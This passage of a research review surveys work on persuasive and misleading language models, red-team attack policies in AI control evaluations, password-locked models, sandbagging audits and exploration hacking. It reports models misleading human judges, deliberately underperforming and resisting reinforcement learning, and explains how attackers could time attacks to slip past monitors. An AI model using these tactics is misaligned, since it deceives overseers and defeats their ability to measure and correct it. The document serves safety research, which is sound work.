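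In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the questions never received the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither could learn much about which answers were correct, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more convincing.

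They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and the full story for both models. Accuracy on the questions rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they again withheld part of the story but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

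Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with either of the other rewards. They found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team told them that the reward model was not shown the story because the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had not seen it either. Those judges, however, could rely on verified quotations.

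The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it does less damage to the experiment as evidence about trained adversaries. People accepted wrong outputs 18 to 24 percentage points more often after the model was trained, even though they could consult the story or the code while checking. Training with a reward that doesn't separate true answers from false ones seems to be an effective way to produce a model that persuades people of falsehoods, whether or not the experimenter intends it.

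Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs with a probe. A similar probe had been almost perfect at recognising sabotage by a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. They conclude that detectors tested on deliberately created deception may fail on deception that arises by accident. Alternatively, the probe may have failed because their model often had no internal representation of the error, in which case there was no deception to detect.

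They did not test the untrained models with a prompt telling them to mislead, so their experiment can't show whether training makes a model better at misleading than prompting does.

### Prompts and selection in political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of prompting with other methods on people. It reports three experiments on political opinions, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between this group's average final rating and the average rating of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

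The models randomly received one of eight prompts. A basic prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Some strategies did worse than the basic prompt.

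The abstract gives gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. These figures don't show on their own that training beat prompting, because 51% is the best single case and 27% is an average across experiments. The 51% gain appears to come from a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about six points to nine.

The researchers also achieved that gain without training the persuader. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a form of best-of-N sampling. Separately, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations.

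| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Evidence prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Imitating successful conversations, Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Selecting replies, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

For commercial models, a better prompt helped more than choosing the best of a dozen or more replies. The researchers suggest that these models write similar replies each time, so choosing among them helps little. An experimenter who wants a stronger adversary from such a model should probably try several prompts before generating more replies.

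The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o's training, but outsiders don't know what those changes were. The study did not include reinforcement learning on people's reactions, which would be the equivalent of the debate training described earlier, but with human judges. It shows that imitation is a poor way to train a persuader, but provides little evidence about how persuasive a model could become with reinforcement learning.

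#### What happened to accuracy

More persuasive models were usually less accurate. With the evidence prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Using a reward model to select replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models, even though the reward model scored only persuasion and nobody asked for falsehoods. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Imitation, which did not increase persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

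The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. The largest Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use invented information than when given the ordinary evidence prompt. That is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more false ones made a model more persuasive.

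### Models against expert persuaders

By 2026, a well-prompted model could beat expert human persuaders at changing people's opinions in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave several leading commercial models an evidence-based prompt and compared them with people on ten UK policy questions.

The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than random crowd workers, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

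The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was not significant. The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 above because each comparison here uses only conversations from the same experiment.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a similar speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the measured difference between them was zero, with a margin of error of under two points, and the AI's factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness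 very closely, although this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused it.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who spoke to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who spoke to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

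### From opinions to checkable facts

The persuaders defended political positions, and a strong case for such a position can often be made from true facts. Someone defending a wrong answer about a short story has fewer true facts to use and has to hide or distort the ones that settle the question. The persuaders' results therefore don't show that a prompted model is now a better liar than the New York students were, and the finding that falsehoods add nothing to persuasion probably doesn't carry over to debates about facts.

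The effect sizes don't carry over to judges' verdicts either, because a 13-point rise in average agreement with a policy is not a 13-point rise in wrong verdicts. The participants also weren't rewarded for reaching a correct answer and heard no opponent, so they were most like judges in a consultancy.

The effect of message length is more likely to carry over. If a model's advantage over people comes mainly from the number of claims it can make, a word limit removes much of that advantage. Carro and colleagues already set such a limit in their debates, as did Michael and colleagues. An overseer who reads a long report from a single model does not have this protection.

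People's difficulty in noticing false claims probably also carries over to judges, because the claims were checkable. In the 2026 conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the models than on their audiences. However, the participants were not trying to catch a liar, and a judge who is trying might notice more. Michael and colleagues' judges were trying to catch one and had verified quotations to help them, but a human liar with no opponent still fooled them 40% of the time.

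## Red-team policies in control evaluations and tests of their strength

Unlike a persuader or debater, which succeeds when someone believes it, the adversary in a control evaluation succeeds when it causes harm that the safeguards fail to stop. The red team has to supply a policy for this adversary, and if that policy is poor, the absence of such harm is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

### What a control evaluation measures

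Developers would use control evaluations mainly in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break down the risk from *scheming*, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does).

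A control evaluation estimates the last factor. The evaluator assumes that the model is hostile, and so does not need to estimate how likely that is. If a hostile model has a 2% chance of causing an unacceptable outcome during a year of use, the total risk for that year is at most 2%, however likely the model is to be hostile.

To measure this factor, the blue team fixes the safeguards and the red team looks for the attack policy that does the most damage. UK AISI describes the red team as using stand-in AIs and environments to simulate what would happen if a developer deployed a misaligned model. Balesni and colleagues propose that the teams take turns before a referee:

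1. The red team names a safety property that it thinks a hostile model could violate, and proposes an attack and a way to test it.
2. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair, and the referee rules on it.
3. The red team runs the test.
4. If the safeguards fail, the blue team improves them and a new round begins. If they hold, the red team makes its next proposal.

The process ends when the red team has no proposals left that the referee will accept, but the red team can reopen it after deployment. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the process has had little practical testing.

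A weak red team would run out of proposals sooner, which would make the safeguards look strong. Balesni and colleagues therefore assume that the red team is better than the model at subverting the safeguards. They know of no reliable way to show this, and they say it may not hold for sufficiently capable models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which sketches a safety case for models that might manipulate people, sets a slightly weaker requirement, that the red team's stand-in be at least as competent as the real model.

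Without such an assumption, the test score is only an upper bound on safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly treats stress tests as better at finding vulnerabilities than at guaranteeing safety.

### Making up for what a prompted policy lacks

The quickest way to get an attack policy is to tell an ordinary model to misbehave. Such a policy can fall short in several ways, each with its own remedy:

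| What the policy may lack | How evaluators can compensate | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Use a version of the model without refusal training, or have people write the attack | Half-hearted execution |
| Planning | Tell the red team how the safeguards work, and let people write the strategy | Strategies that no person would think of |
| Judgment about when to act | Score the policy on the cases where it does best | Opportunities that no test case contains |
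| Practice | Let the red team study failures and try again | Skills that take thousands of attempts to learn |

An adversary's success rate can depend heavily on how well it chooses when to attack. Suppose a policy attacks in all 100 test tasks and succeeds 5% of the time on average, but its success rate is 41% on ten of the tasks and 1% on the other 90. An adversary that recognised those ten tasks and behaved well on the rest would succeed in 41% of its attacks. The evaluator can estimate this figure without building such an adversary, by using half of the runs to find the policy's best tasks and the other half to measure its success rate on them. Using the same runs for both would tend to overestimate the figure, because some tasks would be selected only because the policy got lucky on them.

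Evaluators also have to decide how much to tell the red team. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice in a related setting, where the adversary is a person trying to get dangerous information from an AI assistant. In the most realistic version of the test, red teamers don't know the right answer and are penalized for submitting a wrong one. In the most cautious version, they know the answer in advance and only have to get the assistant to produce it. Clymer and colleagues choose a compromise, in which red teamers don't know the answer but can submit guesses without penalty at a limited rate.

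A red team can try again after a failed attack, which a deployed model might not be able to do. Balesni and colleagues point out that most failed attacks by a real model would probably lead to its discovery, while a red team can learn from its failures. This advantage is smaller when the safeguards could leave failed attempts unnoticed for a long time.

Repeating the same attack without revising it reduces only sampling error, which can still be too large. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

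A safety margin is meant to cover whatever gap remains. If a developer can tolerate a failure rate of 1% and the measured rate is 0.2%, the margin is a factor of five. The new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier raised the highest success rate more than sevenfold, and an increase of that size would exceed this margin. Before choosing a margin, a developer therefore needs evidence about how much a better adversary might raise the failure rate.

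Developers have not always provided such evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for how it accounts for improvements made to a model after its initial training. The framework mentions a "safety buffer", but according to the review, it needed more detail on which improvements the developer had considered and how it had forecast their effects.

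#### Paying people to find flaws

Human red teamers can also be unwilling to try their hardest. Those who work for the developer or own shares in it may not want to delay a release, and any red teamer may get bored. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on practices recommended by UK AISI, suggest hiring contractors on a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they uncover, and dropping those who find much less than the others. They also suggest a public competition that pays only for successes, partly because a varied group tries more approaches.

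Balesni and colleagues also suggest paying the blue team more the fewer rounds it needs before the red team gives up, and limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks. This limit should encourage it to fix the general weakness instead of blocking one particular attack.

### Testing an attack policy's strength

When an attack policy fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the safeguards were good or the policy was bad. Several tests can help.

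One test of a red-team policy's strength is to increase the optimisation pressure and see whether the policy keeps improving. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of harmful requests that each red teamer gets answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Control evaluators could do the same with samples or training steps. If a policy succeeds in 2% of cases after 10 training steps, 4% after 100 and 8% after 1,000, then 8% is a poor estimate of what it could achieve, because its success rate shows no sign of levelling off.

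A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the policy may be close to the best one possible or training may be stuck. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats diminishing returns as evidence that the players have reached only a *local* equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either player but a very different strategy might still do much better.

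Evaluators can also match a policy against later versions of its opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did with their debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest a more demanding version for debate, in which the experimenter freezes one player, Alice, and continues to train the other, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice was probably playing close to its best. In a control evaluation, the red team could freeze the safeguards and continue to train the attacker. A large improvement would show that the original attacker was too weak. These tests measure only relative strength, so an attacker that beats all its predecessors may still be missing an approach that none of them tried.

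A red-team policy's strength can be tested by comparing it with skilled people. If they find successful attacks that the policy misses, given the same information and a reasonable amount of time, the policy is too weak. Matching them is only a minimum requirement when the policy stands in for a very capable model. Prompted models can already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, so an attack policy that depends on persuasion could match a skilled person and still be weaker than the model it represents. Balesni and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by giving human red teamers help from less capable but trusted AI systems.

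The most direct test uses a task on which the adversary should succeed. An evaluator can weaken one of the safeguards and check whether the red team gets through. This measures the chance that an attack succeeds against a bad system, which Kaur's formula depends on. If the policy gets past the weakened safeguards only 2% of the time, 50 failures against the real safeguards divide the odds that they are equally weak by only about 2.7, even if good safeguards would stop every attack. If the policy gets past the weakened safeguards 90% of the time, two failures divide those odds by 100.

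To test whether a red team can bring out a *model's* full ability, the experimenter needs a model whose hidden ability is known.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming problems, for instance, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to write code as bad as a one-billion-parameter model's without the password.

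The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Ordinary prompts brought out only the weak answers, as intended. The study was not a serious test of cleverer prompts, because the researchers had made no special effort to make the models resistant to them.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance on tasks that required a long answer, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

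The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own hidden level of performance. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

Reinforcement learning, which needs someone to recognise a good answer but not to produce one, recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on mathematics, where the weak answers were so rarely correct that training had little to reinforce.

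Greenblatt and colleagues warned that naturally hidden abilities might be harder to recover than those of their locked models, which followed a simple rule, had recently practised the hidden skill, and still made some attempt at each task without the password. In a small experiment with artificial problems, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

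#### What later tests found

The red team's models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* were much harder to expose than simple password-locked ones. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine five models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing internal activations, and it classified only one correctly. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

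Training was still the most effective method. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability, whereas prompting was unreliable. But the same training improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not been holding back, did not help. This fits a side result from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that demonstrations from a subject they had not locked did little to restore performance on the locked subjects.

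The game covered few models, and the ones that hid their abilities in the final round came from one base model. Its results still support fine-tuning an attacker on good examples before concluding that it lacks a skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and it calls for better ways to detect rare or suppressed ones.

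However, good examples may not exist if the model is secretly better at the task than anyone who could demonstrate it. The red team then has to rely on reinforcement learning, which a hostile model might be able to resist.

### Exploration hacking

In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses some of its good counterarguments, in order to hide them from people.

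The algorithm in the Qwen debate experiment updates the model using differences in reward between eight attempts at the same problem. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so a model that could succeed but never does would keep its skill hidden.

If a red team trained the suspect model itself to attack and the model held back, the reward curve would look the same as if the model had attacked and the safeguards had stopped it. The evaluation would then count attacks the model never tried as attacks the safeguards stopped.

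Buhl and colleagues discuss the problem in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest, and the argument requires the debaters to have found approximately the best strategies available. They suspect that exploration hacking is the main way this requirement could fail, though they call this mostly a hunch. They want an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that a model is not giving up large rewards by leaving some strategies untried. Such a guarantee would not require determining whether the model is scheming, which is much harder to define.

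Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee. One proposal is to use best-of-N with a trusted model to estimate the minimum performance training should reach. Suppose the trusted model wins 60% of debates when it submits its best argument out of 100, while the model in training levels off at 40%. The trained model has probably missed better arguments, though ordinary training problems could also explain the gap. If it levels off at 70%, the comparison is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model could beat the trusted one and still be holding back.

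The test with a frozen opponent can fail for a different reason. In self-play, Bob is a copy of Alice and may also avoid its best strategies. Further training then won't expose Alice's weaknesses, and Alice's reward will stay steady even though they remain. Buhl and colleagues expect a good guarantee to need new methods for examining a model's internals.

#### Evidence that models can resist training

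In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) provide the first experimental evidence. They used reinforcement learning to try to recover abilities that models were deliberately suppressing. On one programming benchmark, a model only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform remained well below that level for over 500 steps.

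The instructions given to Kenton and colleagues' deceptive Alice also had little effect once training rewarded correct answers. A test that used only prompted models would have suggested that reinforcement learning easily overcomes resistance.

On a second programming benchmark, about 100 steps of fine-tuning on good solutions restored even the most resistant model to roughly normal performance. Monitoring could also identify the models that were deliberately underperforming. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models often wrote out their reasons for underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow training that is easy to undo.

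They also tested whether leading models that had not learned to resist training would consider doing so. Some reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their situation. The researchers conclude that a weak tendency to act on such a strategy limits these models more than an inability to devise one. The experiments therefore show that such resistance is possible, but not that it occurs in developers' current training runs.

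A red team can reduce its dependence on the suspect model by also building an attacker from a trusted model. The trusted model has no known reason to hold back, but it may be less capable. If it still produces better attacks than the suspect model after similar training, the red team should investigate before relying on the suspect model's result.

### Objections to trained attackers

#### Cost

Training an attacker takes more work than writing a prompt, and the red team may have to repeat that work whenever the safeguards change. But it needs to train attackers only against safeguards that have already survived attacks that take less work. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that a few good demonstrations can be enough training when the model already has the skill. In the auditing game, the blue team did slightly better in 80 hours when it could train the models than in an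 earlier 160 hours when it couldn't, although it already knew the models when the 80 hours began.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations remains expensive, but Jang and colleagues report that leading AI companies already use it to estimate dangerous capabilities before release. The developers whose models pose the greatest risk can therefore afford it.

#### Overfitting to one safeguard

An attacker trained against one monitor may learn to exploit a quirk that no other monitor shares, as with a frozen judge. If the developer plans to deploy that monitor, the quirk is a real weakness and the evaluation should count it. The result is less informative when the developer wants to draw conclusions about a whole type of safeguard or expects to update the monitor often. In those cases, the red team can train the attacker against several versions of the monitor and test it against one it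 has not seen.

An attacker's failure against the new version doesn't prove that version safe, because the attacker may only have learned the old versions' quirks. The red team would have to train another attacker against the new version to find out. Clymer and colleagues' safety case similarly includes repeated testing after deployment, because both the safeguards and the known attacks will change.

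#### Lost general ability

Fine-tuning can damage a model's other skills. One model that Jang and colleagues trained kept its general knowledge but became worse at mathematical reasoning, probably because it had copied the reasoning style of its training examples.

Testing the model before and after training would reveal much of the damage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* required the red team's harmless models to stay within five percentage points of the original model on every test in the game, and a red team could apply a similar limit to its attackers. The red team should also keep the prompted policy and report the result of whichever policy does more harm, so that adding a trained attacker cannot make the safeguards look better than before.

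#### Doubtful resemblance to a misaligned model

A model that researchers train to attack may behave differently from one that becomes misaligned by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that its trained models may be harder to detect than accidental ones, partly because they don't reason about their strategy in writing. A model that did might be easier to catch, or might adapt better to attempts to expose it.

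Training may also give an attacker skills that the deployed model lacks. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model's accessible behaviours more likely from training that expands the range of behaviours it can reach. According to the paper, the training method alone doesn't determine which happens, since imitating expert demonstrations can teach new behaviour and reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do.

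If training gave the attacker new skills, the evaluation may underestimate the safety of the deployed model. Google DeepMind's paper accepts such unrealistic advantages to make a stress test more cautious, but this may lead a developer to restrict a useful model unnecessarily. A red team that breaks the safeguards should therefore check whether the original model ever produces a similar attack when sampled many times or given more help in the prompt.

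How closely a red-team policy must resemble the real model depends on the safeguard being tested. A monitor that sees only a model's actions will respond the same way to the same action, whether the model learned it from a red team or developed it by accident. To test such a monitor, the red-team policy has to be as capable as the real model but does not have to think like it.

A detector that reads a model's reasoning or internal activations may catch one model and miss another that takes the same action for different internal reasons. This may be why Wen and colleagues' probe failed on accidentally misleading programs, although a similar probe had worked on deliberate sabotage. A control evaluation should therefore report how well the safeguards perform both with and without such detectors.
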